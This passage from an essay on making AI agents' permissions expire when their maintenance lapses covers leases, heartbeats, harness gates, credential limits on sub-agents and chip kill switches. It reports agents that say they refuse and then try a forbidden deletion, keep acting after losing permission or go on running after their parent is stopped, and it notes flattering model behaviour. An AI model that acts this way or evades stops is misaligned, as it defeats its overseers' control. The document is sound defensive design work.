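All this assumes that an inspection finds every fault. If the technician takes the chlorine sensor out and tests it in a solution of known strength, the test would reveal drift in the sensor, but not a clogged pipe that feeds it stale water. Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that a perfect test must match the conditions of real use, reveal every hidden fault and cause no new ones, and that any repair must leave the device as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic, though sometimes realistic enough.

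Their remedy is to split the faults into those that the regular test can find and those that only a full overhaul can find. If the regular test finds a share C of faults, and overhauls happen every T₂ days, the average chance of a hidden fault is about

CλT/2 + (1 − C)λT₂/2

If the monthly recalibration finds 80% of faults and an overhaul every 360 days finds the rest, the first term is 1.2% and the second is 3.6%, so the average is nearly 5% instead of 1.5%. The 20% of faults that recalibration misses account for three quarters of the risk. More frequent recalibration would barely help, so the money would be better spent on an earlier overhaul or a test that includes the pipe.

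A limited test can be very useful if it is easy enough to repeat often. Fully closing a shutdown valve usually means stopping the plant, so operators may move it only about 15% of the way, far enough to show whether it is stuck. The same formula covers these *partial tests*. If a quick check every five days found 60% of the waterworks' faults and the monthly inspection found the rest, the average would fall from 1.5% to 0.75%.

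A second or third sensor also helps, but faults that affect every sensor at once limit the benefit. With three independent sensors and a rule that follows the majority, the average chance of a hidden failure is roughly (λT)², or 0.09% for the waterworks. If a tenth of faults are shared, as a technician's mistake might be, the average rises to about 0.22%, and shared faults account for two thirds of that. Three AI agents built on the same model would probably share most of their faults, so a majority vote among them would add much less protection than a vote among three sensors.

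### The day to switch

On day 31 the technician hasn't come. Each evening, the site can either let the agent use the sensor for another day or switch to the fixed dose. The choice depends on p(t), h and three other quantities. Let c be the daily cost of the fallback, including the caretaker's time and the poorer control of chlorine. Let K be the one-off cost of switching, for example of sending someone to set the pump and show the caretaker what to do. Let μ be the chance that the technician comes on any given day.

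Now compare switching tonight with waiting until tomorrow night. Waiting exposes the town to an expected harm of p(t)h, but it saves a day of the fallback, so the extra cost is p(t)h − c. In return, the technician may arrive during the day, and then the site never has to switch. That saves K with probability μ, so the expected saving is μK. The site should wait as long as the extra cost is smaller than the saving, and switch when

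p(t)h − c = μK

Looking only one day ahead is enough here because p keeps rising while the other quantities stay the same, so once waiting becomes worse than stopping, it stays worse.

Suppose h is 100 and c is 5. If switching costs nothing (K = 0), the site should switch when p reaches 5%, on about day 51. If K is 20 and the technician is away for four days on average, μ is 0.25 and μK is 5, so the site should switch when p reaches 10%, on day 105.

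| What the site switches to | Cost per day (c) | Cost of switching (K) | Average absence | Chance of a fault that justifies switching | Day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed dose | 5 | 0 | Any | 5% | 51 |
| Fixed dose | 5 | 20 | 4 days | 10% | 105 |
| Fixed dose | 5 | 20 | 20 days | 6% | 62 |
| Fixed dose | 5 | 20 | Permanent | 5% | 51 |
| No chlorine at all | 200 | Any | Any | None is high enough | Never |

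A full stop is never worthwhile, because water with no disinfectant costs 200 a day, while even a sensor that is certainly wrong costs only 100. The fallback therefore has to be designed before the timer. A better fallback lowers c and lets the site act sooner, but if the fallback is bad enough, it is best never to stop.

These costs are invented, so the exact days mean little, and they are sensitive to the inputs. Raising λ from 0.001 to 0.003 would move the switch from day 51 to day 17, before the inspection was due. Doubling h would move it to day 25. Leftover faults also bring the switch forward. If the monthly inspection misses a fifth of faults and the last overhaul was 100 days before it, the sensor starts the month with a 2% chance of a hidden fault, and the site should make the switch on day 31. About 256 days after an overhaul, that starting chance reaches 5%, and the site should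 switch even if the sensor passed its monthly inspection that morning.

The rule relies on several other assumptions:

- The daily chance of drift is constant. If the sensor wears out with age, p will rise faster later on.
- The fallback keeps working at the same cost. If the caretaker gets bored and skips tests, c will rise.
- The technician's absence has nothing to do with the fault. If a flood may have caused both, p should jump on the day of the flood.
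- The harm stops as soon as somebody fixes the sensor.

A designer can relax any of these with more arithmetic. It is harder to put an illness and a caretaker's wages into the same units. There is no neutral way to do this, but anyone who picks a date has done it implicitly, and it seems better to write the numbers down so that others can object to them.

#### If the maintainers may never return

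The table shows that the longer the maintainers will be away, the sooner the site should switch. The only reason to delay past day 51 is the hope of avoiding the switching cost, K, altogether. If the technician is never coming back, the site will have to pay K anyway, so it gains nothing by delaying.

The inspection was due on day 30, so by day 105 the technician is 75 days late. If the technician really had a one in four chance of returning each day, the chance of a wait that long would be less than one in two billion. Anyone still waiting on day 105 should have concluded much earlier that the estimate of μ was wrong.

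A better model includes the possibility of a permanent absence from the start. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a missed visit means the technician has gone for good, and otherwise a 25% chance of a return each day. Each day without a visit makes a permanent absence more likely. After three weeks its probability is about 80%, and the chance of a return the next day has fallen from 25% to about 5%. With the 1% chance included, the best day to switch is about day 55, which is 50 days earlier than without it.

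So a timer should give less weight to the chance of a return as the silence continues, rather than use the average absence from ordinary months. Alternatively, it can simply assume the absence is permanent, which for the waterworks is only four days more cautious. If the operator has evidence that the maintainers have gone, such as a cancelled contract, the timer should make that assumption immediately.

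#### Harm that nobody can undo

The rule treats ten bad days as ten times as harmful as one. This may be roughly true of slightly under-chlorinated water, but not of an insulin overdose or a deleted archive, where most of the damage happens at once and remains after somebody fixes the fault.

One response is to include the full loss in h. If h is 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 0.5% and the switch comes on day 5. The 30-day validity period is then too long, and the designer should shorten it or remove the dangerous action from the machine's control.

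*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) argues that expected performance is a weak guide in high-stakes settings because rare situations can account for most of the harm. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it is a strong one when the loss is so large that no amount of normal operation would make up for it. In those cases the designer can set a ceiling on p and ignore the losses from using the fallback. The ceiling should apply to the fallback as well, since stopping can also kill people.

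An AI agent's powers don't all have to expire on the same day, since some are often much more dangerous than others. Suppose that withdrawing any one power costs 5 a day, and that a faulty agent would do harm worth 1 a day by searching records, 100 by issuing refunds and 1,000 by deleting accounts. With λ still at 0.001 and no cost of switching, the agent should lose the power to delete on day 5 and the power to refund on day 51. It could keep searching indefinitely, because even if it were certain to be faulty, the harm would be less than the cost of withdrawing search. In practice λ would differ between these jobs, but the order would probably be the same.

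### Late tests at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants have dealt with late inspections for decades, mostly by judgment rather than calculation. The NRC's *Westinghouse STS* (standard technical specifications) contains the current rules for one common type of plant. It calls a routine test a surveillance, and two of its surveillance requirements (SRs) deal with lateness.

Under SR 3.0.2, a test counts as on time if it happens within 1.25 times the stated interval, so operators can do a 12-hour check after 15 hours, or a 92-day test after 115 days. The NRC's *AP1000 STS*, the equivalent rules for a newer reactor design, explains that the extension makes scheduling easier and lets operators avoid testing at an awkward moment, such as during other maintenance. It also says the extension does little harm to reliability, because the most likely result of any test is a pass.

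The formula is roughly consistent with this. A plant that used the whole extension every time would raise its average chance of a hidden fault by a quarter, from 1.5% to 1.9% with the waterworks' numbers. But that would in effect lengthen the interval, and the NRC says operators shouldn't use the extension repeatedly to do that.

SR 3.0.3 applies when operators discover that they missed a test even with the extension. While they arrange the test, they may treat the equipment as working for 24 hours or one full test interval, whichever is longer. They must have good reason to expect it to pass, and they must evaluate the risk if the delay exceeds 24 hours. If the time runs out or the equipment fails the test, they must immediately treat it as out of service.

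The next step depends on the equipment, and the rules often allow a fixed time to repair it. If the rules provide no remedy, or the operators can't complete it, the NRC requires the plant to shut down in stages, starting within an hour and reaching hot standby within seven hours and cold shutdown within 37.

After its 1987 letter about unnecessary shutdowns, the NRC at first allowed a delay of 24 hours or one test interval, whichever was shorter. The NRC's *Beaver Valley Power Station, Unit Nos. 1 and 2* (2003), which approved the longer allowance for two reactors in Pennsylvania, says that the 24 hours came from "engineering judgment" because there were no suitable tools for working out a delay case by case. By then, another rule already required plants to assess the risks of maintenance work, so the NRC could ask for a calculation instead of relying on one number. According to a notice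 in the Federal Register (2001), the extra evaluation should establish how long the plant can safely extend the interval.

The longer allowance fits the stopping rule. A nuclear plant has a large K, because shutting down and restarting always adds some risk, as Rausand and Lundteigen point out. It also has a high μ, because the people who can do the test are usually in the building. Both are reasons to wait. An unstaffed waterworks with a low-risk fallback has neither reason, so copying the nuclear allowance there would be a mistake.

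Another part of the rule would be dangerous at an unstaffed site. The delay under SR 3.0.3 starts when somebody discovers the missed test, not when the test was due. With a 30-day interval, the waterworks could run to day 37 on the extension and, if somebody discovered the lapse on day 38, keep running until day 68, when p would be 6.6%. If nobody discovered it, the delay would never start and the site could run indefinitely. A lapse-triggered stop therefore has to count from the last completed inspection.

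The rule's standard of evidence is more worth copying. The longer it has been since the last test, the more rigorous a case the NRC wants for expecting the equipment to pass. If the test was recent, reviewing the equipment's history may be enough. If the last test was long ago, or the equipment has never been tested, the operators need objective evidence that gives a high degree of confidence. For a relay contact that one test left out, they could point to earlier tests that included it, or to a different test that exercised it. They can't rely only on how similar equipment behaves.

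Plants can also change the interval itself. In response to an application from May 2024, the NRC allowed the Hope Creek plant in New Jersey to extend some intervals from 18 months to 24. If λ stays the same, that raises the average chance of a hidden fault by a third, so a plant has to justify the extension by showing that λ is low or the consequence is tolerable. The TSTF, an industry task force on these specifications, has worked out how plants can justify a one-time extension, using rescheduling during the pandemic as its example. Deciding on an extension in advance is much better than discovering afterwards that nobody did the test.

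### Why the calendar suits AI agents badly

A chlorine sensor ages even if nobody touches it, but the numbers inside a trained language model don't change on their own. If an agent passes its tests on Monday, and nothing about its model, instructions, tools or work changes, there is little reason to expect it to be worse on Friday. Its failures mostly come from faults the tests missed and from changes in the agent or its surroundings.

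The best-known case of the second kind came in April 2020, when the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model hadn't changed, but Covid had changed the mix of patients, which led to too many false alerts. A yearly inspection would have caught this only by luck. Staff noticed because the false alerts annoyed them. If the change had instead made the model miss cases, they might have taken much longer to find out.

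Suppliers also change models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model too flattering. The update had done well in OpenAI's usual pre-release tests, which did not detect this problem.

An agent's behaviour can change while its model stays the same. In August and September 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some of their answers worse. One bug sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting. A customer's records would have shown the same model, the same instructions and a valid test result throughout.

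An agent's behaviour can change within a single job. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, gave seven language models access to files and a tool for running code, then let each work for up to ten turns. When asked to delete a patient's record "just for fun", one agent refused in writing, then read the file several times and finally tried to run code to delete the record. In a harmless task, an agent calculated an average profit correctly, then repeated the calculation until it ran out of turns.

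This is limited evidence about today's agents, because it covers only four tasks and the models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. It also doesn't measure drift over weeks of use. But it shows that a test of an agent's first answer can miss what the agent does nine steps later. A monthly inspection can't catch a failure that develops in ten turns, so the tests need to include whole jobs, and something has to monitor the agent's actions while it works.

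Yu and colleagues propose a separate software layer that compares an agent's actions with its stated intentions and ends the run if the agent starts repeating itself. When they simulated this on their recorded failures, the layer caught the violations without stopping the one harmless task. That is promising, but a single harmless task is little evidence of how often the layer would wrongly stop ordinary work.

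These incidents show that deployed models change in ways that matter, but they don't provide a failure rate, λ. Incidents become public when they are large or embarrassing, and nobody counts the weeks in which a model worked normally. An organisation that wants to estimate λ for its own agent will probably have to keep a record of its retests, including those that found no problem.

Testing will also require many cases. If an agent gets all 100 of 100 cases right, its true failure rate on such cases could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 cases without a mistake. These figures apply only to the kinds of situation in the test. Dai and colleagues mention a Waymo recall disclosed in December 2025 over software that could make its driverless cars pass stopped school buses. Thousands of test cases without a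 school bus would not have revealed that fault.

### Ending validity when something changes

Nuclear plants already tie some tests to events. The NRC requires operators to move each control rod a short way every 92 days to check that it can move. Operators measure how fast the rods drop all the way only after someone has removed the reactor's lid, and they must do this before restarting the chain reaction. Other tests are due within 12 hours after the reactor reaches a quarter of its full power. The 25% extension doesn't apply to tests required once after an event. Under the NRC's *Testing and Maintenance of Equipment Important to Risk* (2026), inspectors sample 30 to 35 tests a year at most sites, including both routine tests and tests that follow maintenance.

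An AI agent needs the same two kinds of test, but with the balance reversed: most of its retests should follow events, and the calendar should be a backstop. The formula for p is easy to adapt. Let p₀ be the chance that the agent had a fault that its tests missed, and let q be the chance that a particular change breaks something without any sign. After n such changes, the chance of a hidden fault is

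p = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − q)^n

With p₀ at 1% and q at 3%, one untested update brings p to about 4% and a second to nearly 7%. If the threshold is 5%, as it is for the waterworks, the second update ends the agent's validity even if both arrive on the same afternoon. If q is 5% or more, a single update is enough to end it.

Nobody knows q well, and it must vary widely between changes. Correcting a spelling in the agent's instructions is probably harmless, while a new model could change almost anything. An operator could estimate q for each change, but whoever makes the estimate usually wants the change to go ahead. A simple default seems safer, in which any change to the model, instructions, tools or permissions ends the validity period at once unless the operator has listed it in advance as an exception.

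Stopping the agent at every update would be intolerable, but it is usually avoidable because most changes are under somebody's control. The operator can keep the agent on the version that passed, test the new version on a copy that can't act, and switch once it passes, so the validity period never lapses. This works only if the supplier offers fixed versions and keeps the old one available until the new one passes. When the supplier announces a retirement date for a version, that date becomes the deadline for testing the next one.

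Changes in the conditions the agent works in are harder to spot, because nobody issues a notice when the patients or the river change. The operator can record the range of conditions that the tests covered and have a simple program compare each day's inputs with it. For example, if every test of the waterworks' agent used river water between 4 and 20 degrees with little mud in it, water at 2 degrees after a storm is outside the tested range. The program should then end the agent's validity and hand the pump to the simple controller. The program can't detect important changes that the site doesn't measure, such as a new pollutant.

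Some changes will always go unnoticed, just as most customers would have missed the faults in Anthropic's servers. A calendar limit on the validity period covers these changes. If they happen about once a month, and each has a 3% chance of breaking something, the chance of a new hidden fault is about 0.001 per day. This equals the λ for the chlorine sensor, so the earlier formulas apply, including the one for partial tests. A short set of test cases is easy to run on an AI agent every night, and it would shorten the time the most common faults stay hidden.

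Someone also has to act on the results. Dai and colleagues propose that an agent should get more freedom only when each safety property has a measurable signal, an action chosen in advance and a named owner to whom problems go. For the waterworks' agent, the signal might be a new model version or river water outside the tested range, and the action would be a switch to the simple controller. But the owner may be the person who has stopped coming, so the switch has to happen without them. The owner should be needed only to put the agent back in control.

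## Building the timer, the heartbeat and the stop

A switch that works without its owner needs a way to detect that the owner has gone. Railways have used a dead man's pedal or handle for more than a century, and engineers have since applied the same idea to computers, networks and digital keys. These devices all act when an expected signal stops, but none can detect a missed inspection directly. They can therefore fail to act after a missed inspection if something other than a maintainer doing the job keeps producing the signal.

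### From the dead man's pedal to the expiring key

A pressed pedal shows only that something is holding it down, and in the Waterfall train accident that was the driver's body. Rail Express' *NSW State Rail failed to manage safety* (2004) reported that the accident killed seven people and that the official inquiry listed the dead man's device among the systemic causes. According to WSWS (2004), a socialist news site, the inquiry also found that managers had ignored warnings about the device since 1988, including at least three expert reports in the 1990s. People also sometimes defeat these devices on purpose. A powerboat's kill cord stops the engine if the driver falls overboard, but some drivers clip it to the boat instead of themselves.

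The experts at Waterfall had recommended a second device that would make drivers press a button regularly. Pressing a button shows that the driver can respond to a prompt, but people can learn to do that almost without thinking. A better signal is hard to produce without doing the check. At the waterworks, the caretaker could type in the result of the daily chlorine test instead of pressing a button marked "OK". A bored caretaker could still type 1.0 every day without testing, so the water company might occasionally send a sealed sample whose strength only it knows.

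A *watchdog timer* does for a program what the pedal does for a driver. It is a counter, separate from the main processor, that counts down and restarts the computer when it reaches zero. A working program keeps resetting the counter. Each reset proves only that the line of code responsible for it still runs. If a programmer puts that line in a routine that runs automatically every second, it may keep running after the rest of the program has frozen. It is safer to have each important part of the program set a flag when it finishes its work, and to reset the counter only when all the flags are set.

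Many spacecraft have a similar timer that any valid command from Earth resets. If it runs out, the spacecraft tries its backup receivers and other settings in turn until a command gets through. Voyager 2 recovered from a receiver failure this way. Restarting is a good response to a frozen program, but an overdue test will still be overdue afterward. An agent's deadline should be stored in memory that survives a restart, or each restart will give the agent another month.

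A heartbeat does the watchdog's job over a network, and it too can continue for months after people have stopped paying attention.

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the lease for computers that keep copies of files from a shared server. The server gives a computer the right to use its copy for, say, 10 seconds, and won't change the original during that time without the computer's approval. If the computer crashes or loses its connection, the server waits for the lease to expire before making the change. Leases are useful for stopping an agent because nobody has to deliver a stop order. However, an unexpired lease proves only that a person or program recently granted permission, not that the reasons for granting it still hold or that the holder will stop when it expires.

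An *expiring credential* is a digital key with an end date. The tool that receives it checks the date before acting, so the holder's cooperation matters less. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes lending agents extra permissions this way. In one example, an agent can read data for up to 60 minutes but change it for up to only 20. The issuer withdraws the permissions when the time is up, whether or not the agent cooperates.

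An agent with a valid credential can still take an action that isn't allowed. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to buy one item. It passes the job to two other agents, each with permission to buy one, and they buy two. To prevent this, the system has to check a shared record and reserve the item there in a single step before the purchase, so that only one agent can claim it.

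The maintainer can tie these short-lived permissions to the inspection by having the program that renews an agent's lease check the date of the last passed test. The program stops renewing the lease once the validity period and any grace period have ended. With a one-minute lease, the agent loses its permission about a minute after the deadline, and the maintainer can also withdraw it early, for example after an untested update. But a broken network link will stop a properly tested agent just as quickly. A remote site like the waterworks may do better with a lease that lasts a day, or even until the planned switching date, although nobody can then count on withdrawing it before it expires.

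### How long a lease really lasts

Suppose a server gives an agent a 60-second lease, and either clock may be wrong by up to 1%. If the agent's clock runs 1% slow, it takes 60/0.99 = 60.6 real seconds to count to 60. If the server's clock runs 1% fast, it will have counted 1% more than that. So the server has to wait until its own clock has counted

60 × 1.01/0.99 = 61.2 seconds

before it can assume that the agent has stopped.

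Gray and Cheriton identified two dangerous errors, a fast clock at the grantor and a slow clock at the holder. The opposite errors only make the holder stop or renew a little early. Gray and Cheriton also noted that the two clocks can show different times of day, as long as their drift has a known limit and the grantor sends a duration instead of an end time.

An error of 1% is pessimistic. Deochake's *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (2026) puts the drift of an ordinary quartz clock at about 1.7 seconds a day, which is less than a minute over a 30-day validity period. A clock that jumps is more dangerous than one that drifts. If a power cut resets the date in the waterworks' controller to 1 January 2000, a deadline in 2026 will seem decades away. The controller should store the latest date it has recorded and treat any earlier date as a lapse.

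Messages can also arrive late. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, mentions an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed data for about 90 seconds. If an agent started counting its 60-second lease when a message that late arrived, the lease would already have expired on the server. The agent should count from when it requested the lease.

The server also has to allow for actions already under way. If the agent tells a valve to open in the last second of its lease, and the valve takes 30 seconds to move, it could still be moving 91.2 seconds after the lease began.

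#### Commands that arrive after the deadline

Kleppmann describes a harder problem. A program checks its lease and finds a few seconds left, but before it can act, the computer pauses it for a minute, perhaps to free unused memory. When the program resumes, it sends its command even though the lease has expired. Checking the lease again just before sending doesn't fix this, because the pause can come after that check too.

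His solution is to have the recipient check each command. Each lease has a higher number than the last, and every command is marked with its lease's number. If one program holds lease 33 and another later receives lease 34, the storage system rejects anything marked 33 once it has processed a command marked 34. After a lapse there may be no new holder to send a command marked 34, so the pump's controller has to run its own countdown and reject commands marked 33 when the time is up.

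A check that went out of date helped cause a major outage at Amazon's cloud computing business in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes several programs that update the internet addresses of a widely used database. One program checked that its list of addresses was newer than the current one, then hit long delays. Meanwhile, another program installed an even newer list. The first program then overwrote that list with its own, which was now out of date. A clean-up process deleted the outdated list, leaving the database with no addresses.

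A fast agent can do a lot during even a short delay. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) points out that someone making one request a second can make 60 unauthorised requests in a minute. An agent making 100 a second could make 6,000. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to model a leading AI company, and raises a similar concern about a 30-minute delay in monitoring AI coding agents. A lease can limit the number of actions as well as the time, for example to 50 actions or 60 seconds, whichever comes first.

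### How often the stop is a mistake

Suppose a maintainer's computer sends an agent a heartbeat every 20 seconds and the network loses 1% of them at random. If the agent stopped whenever one went missing, it would stop about every half hour, so it is better to wait for several misses in a row. If it waited for three, it would stop falsely about 1.6 times a year, because the computer sends about 1.58 million heartbeats a year and the chance of losing three particular ones in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million.

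| Misses in a row before stopping | Time without a heartbeat | False stops per agent per year | False stops among 1,000 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 40 seconds | 156 | About 430 a day |
| 3 | 60 seconds | 1.6 | About four a day |
| 4 | 80 seconds | 0.016 | 16 a year |
| 5 | 100 seconds | 0.00016 | One every six years |

An operator with one agent might accept the three-miss rule, but an operator with 1,000 agents would restart four of them a day. Waiting for five misses nearly eliminates false stops but lets an agent run unsupervised for 40 more seconds.

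These figures are only right if each loss is independent of the others. In practice, when a cable fails or a server restarts, every heartbeat goes missing until somebody fixes it. Suppose the network still loses 1% of heartbeats overall, but each loss has a 50% chance of being followed by another. The three-miss rule would then cause nearly 2,000 false stops per agent each year instead of 1.6. A five-miss rule would still cause about 490. An operator should therefore measure how long the gaps in the signal last, since the average loss rate is almost useless for choosing the rule.

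Deochake tested a heartbeat system in a simulation that also assumed independent losses. With heartbeats every 10 seconds, a 30-second limit on their age and 10% of them lost, the system wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. Sending each heartbeat by two routes cut this to 0.01%, but two routes that share a cable would help much less. At 1% loss, no agent missed more than one heartbeat in a row, yet the system still refused 0.01% of requests. That is about the rate one would expect if a few agents lost their first heartbeat and had no earlier one to use, so an agent should probably receive a heartbeat before it starts work.

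Leases have the same weakness. A program in Amazon's cloud manages physical servers and holds a lease on each one, which it renews every few minutes. Renewal depended on the database that lost its addresses, so leases across the region expired over the next two and a half hours. When the database came back, the program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that new leases expired before it could finish. Engineers needed another three hours to clear the backlog. When a whole fleet loses its permission at once, restoring it can be a separate problem from the original fault.

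However, the effect of a lapse was well chosen. A server without a lease couldn't accept new customers' programs, but the programs already on it kept running. That is much like letting an AI agent finish its current task but not start another.

#### Combining several checkers

Another way to reduce mistakes is to have several checkers vote on whether a lapse has occurred. Suppose each checker misses 1% of real lapses and reports a lapse 1% of the time when there is none. If their mistakes are independent, the results are as follows.

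| Rule for stopping | Missed lapses | False stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One checker | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two checkers | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| At least two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

One-of-two voting misses a lapse only if both checkers fail, but a false alarm from either one causes a false stop. Two-of-three voting makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single checker. Compared with one-of-two, it misses three times as many lapses but causes about a sixty-seventh as many false stops. One-of-two can still be the better choice when a false stop does almost no harm, such as when a simple controller can take over from the agent unnoticed.

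One-of-two loses nearly all its advantage in catching lapses if the checkers share some of their mistakes. If a tenth of their errors affect all of them at once, both rules miss slightly more than 0.1% of lapses, but one-of-two still causes false stops 1.9% of the time, against 0.12% for two-of-three.

The waterworks could use three kinds of evidence to check that the technician recalibrated the chlorine sensor: the technician's signed entry in the maintenance record, a drop in the stock of test solution, and the sensor's readings, which should jump when the technician puts the sensor in a solution of known strength. Somebody who filled in the record without doing the work would then have to fake at least one of the others. Three programs that read the same record would share most of their mistakes.

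### Where the stop should sit

A designer could put an AI agent's stop in several places. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model surrounded by software. Part of this software, the *harness*, turns the model's output into actions and returns the results to the model. The tools and equipment that the agent uses are outside the harness.

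The model's instructions are the weakest place to put the stop, because they rely on the model to stop when its tests expire, which is when its reliability is in doubt. Deochake tested an agent that was told to ignore authentication errors and keep working. When the only safeguards were inside the agent's own software, it made 20 tool calls after losing its permission. When each tool call required valid permission, the agent still tried to continue, but all 10 attempts failed. A stop outside the agent is even more important if the agent has a reason to secure its own renewal.

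The harness is a better place, but it can also let actions through. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used software frameworks for building agents and found that in all six, an action could still take effect after somebody cancelled the run. Five could pause for a person's approval, but all five could let one action go ahead while another was waiting. The second fault may be uncommon in everyday use, since models in a more realistic test made their changes one at a time. Khan's remedy, a gate outside the framework, blocked every fault he had measured. It works only if every action has to pass through it, so an agent with a second connection to the pump could bypass it.

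The stop can also go in the credentials, the connection to each tool, or the power supply. Expiring credentials suit an agent that works mainly with online services, as long as each service checks the expiry date on every request, not just at login. A gate on the tool connections suits older equipment that can't check credentials itself. Cutting the power to the agent's computer works even if all the software has failed, but it also stops harmless work such as keeping records.

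At the waterworks, the stop belongs in the controller attached to the chlorine pump. The controller stores the deadline when the agent's permission expires, and accepts dose settings from the agent only until then. After that it pumps the fixed dose. It doesn't need a message to do this, so a broken network link can't prevent the stop. The agent must not have the password that changes the deadline. The power switch should cut power to the agent's computer rather than the pump, because the town still needs chlorine.

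### Sub-agents that keep running

Many agents split a large job among *sub-agents* that they start and direct. Stopping the parent agent doesn't necessarily stop its sub-agents. Deochake, of the security company SentinelOne, gives the example of a coding agent that starts 50 sub-agents to repair a company's software. The parent begins to introduce security flaws, and the operator shuts it down. But each sub-agent has a credential that is valid for an hour, so all 50 can keep changing the software until their credentials expire.

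His solution makes each sub-agent's permission depend on its parent. Every 10 seconds, the parent issues a digitally signed, timestamped heartbeat. A sub-agent must include a recent heartbeat in each tool request. The tool checks the signature and rejects the request if the heartbeat is more than 30 seconds old. When the parent stops, its sub-agents lose access within 40 seconds, plus any clock error. The tool needs only its own clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so the check works even if the network has failed.

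Deochake tried this with five sub-agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an older model. With ordinary one-hour credentials, they made 175 more tool calls in the 45 seconds after he stopped their parent, and could have continued for most of an hour. In a version of his system with a 20-second limit, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and then none. In a larger test with four levels, stopping the top agent cut off the other 48 agents within 16 seconds. The model's age probably matters little, because the tools enforce the limit.

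Forty-eight calls can still do damage, and the system relies on somebody stopping the parent. A parent that is misbehaving or overdue for testing can keep producing heartbeats. For a lapsed test to trigger the stop, the parent's permission to sign heartbeats should expire when its own tests do. Anyone who steals the parent's signing key can also produce valid heartbeats until the tools start rejecting that key.

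A simpler protection is to limit how long each sub-agent can run. Yakung (2026), in *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)*, proposes that no sub-agent's credential can outlast its parent's. This is an individual's draft, not an accepted standard, but the rule seems essential. Without it, an agent with one minute left could give a sub-agent a new one-hour credential, that sub-agent could do the same an hour later, and the chain might never end. With the rule, every credential in the chain expires no later than the first agent's. The rule doesn't stop sub-agents if their parent stops early, so the operator may want heartbeats as well.

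*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may have used its credential to create another one or to start a job that no longer needs it. For example, if an agent had scheduled a program to delete old files every night, withdrawing the agent's credential would not stop that program. The operator needs a list of everything an agent has started, and should treat anything with an unknown status as still running. Giving each scheduled job its own end date when the agent creates it also helps.

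### Chips that need their permission renewed

All these methods assume that the people who control the tools want the stop to work. Some researchers want to build the lease into the chips that run AI models, so that it would work even if a chip's owner didn't want it to. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, calls this a "deadman's switch" and argues that only this approach would work, because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

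In his design, each chip contains thousands of small security circuits. Each circuit generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to an authoriser, such as a national regulator. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number. If the signature is valid, the circuit adds to a stored allowance, which falls with every operation the circuit performs. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit blocks some essential part of the chip's work. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Each licence works for only one random number, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. Because the allowance counts operations instead of seconds, nobody can extend it by slowing a clock.

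Petrie estimates that each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use about 0.5% of the transistors in an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. He wants so many because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. His earlier proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), relied on firmware, the software built into a chip. That approach might have worked on existing chips within a year, but it would have been easier to defeat.

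These proposals are mostly about controlling who can develop AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licensing as a "pause button" that governments or international bodies could use to halt large AI projects. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests licensing for chips exported to countries where theft or resale is likely, and includes a milder version in which an unlicensed chip slows down instead of stopping.

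Some objections to them are practical. Petrie acknowledges that new chips take years to design and manufacture, and that replacing the old ones takes longer. Chip designers would have to cooperate. Each renewal would also send about 10 kilobytes of data out of the data centre, which could worry operators who keep their computers off the internet to prevent leaks.

The bigger objection is that whoever controls the signing keys controls the chips. A thief with the keys could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy of the keys would stop the chips permanently. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to approve each use. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had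 summoned the company over suspicions that somebody could shut down its H20 chips remotely. Many buyers would presumably be reluctant to depend on a foreign government for permission to use their own computers.

Having thousands of circuits makes a chip harder to run without permission but easier to stop by mistake or sabotage, so it doesn't answer this objection. If any one of 10,000 circuits can spoil the chip's work, the chip has one-of-10,000 voting. Even if each circuit had a one-in-a-million chance of a fault that made it block wrongly, about 1% of chips would be affected. Petrie expects chip designers can manage such faults as they do in other parts of a chip. That may be right, but nobody has yet built one of these chips.

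Chip licences would also make a poor first response to an overdue inspection. A chip cannot tell whether it is running an untested agent or a hospital's records system, although Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular AI models. The chip might also stop an agent halfway through a task. A water company can stop its own agent more easily with an expiring credential and a controller on the pump. Chip licences make more sense for a government that wants to stop somebody who has the hardware and intends to keep using it.

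## Planning for maintainers who withdraw

If a machine stops when an inspection lapses, whoever does the inspections can shut it down by staying away. A government that licenses chips intends this, but at a waterworks it is an unwelcome side effect, and the technician who stays away may not want it either. The stopping rule treated the technician's return as random, but the people running a site usually know something about why nobody came, and the reason helps predict how long the absence will last.

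### Why maintainers stop coming

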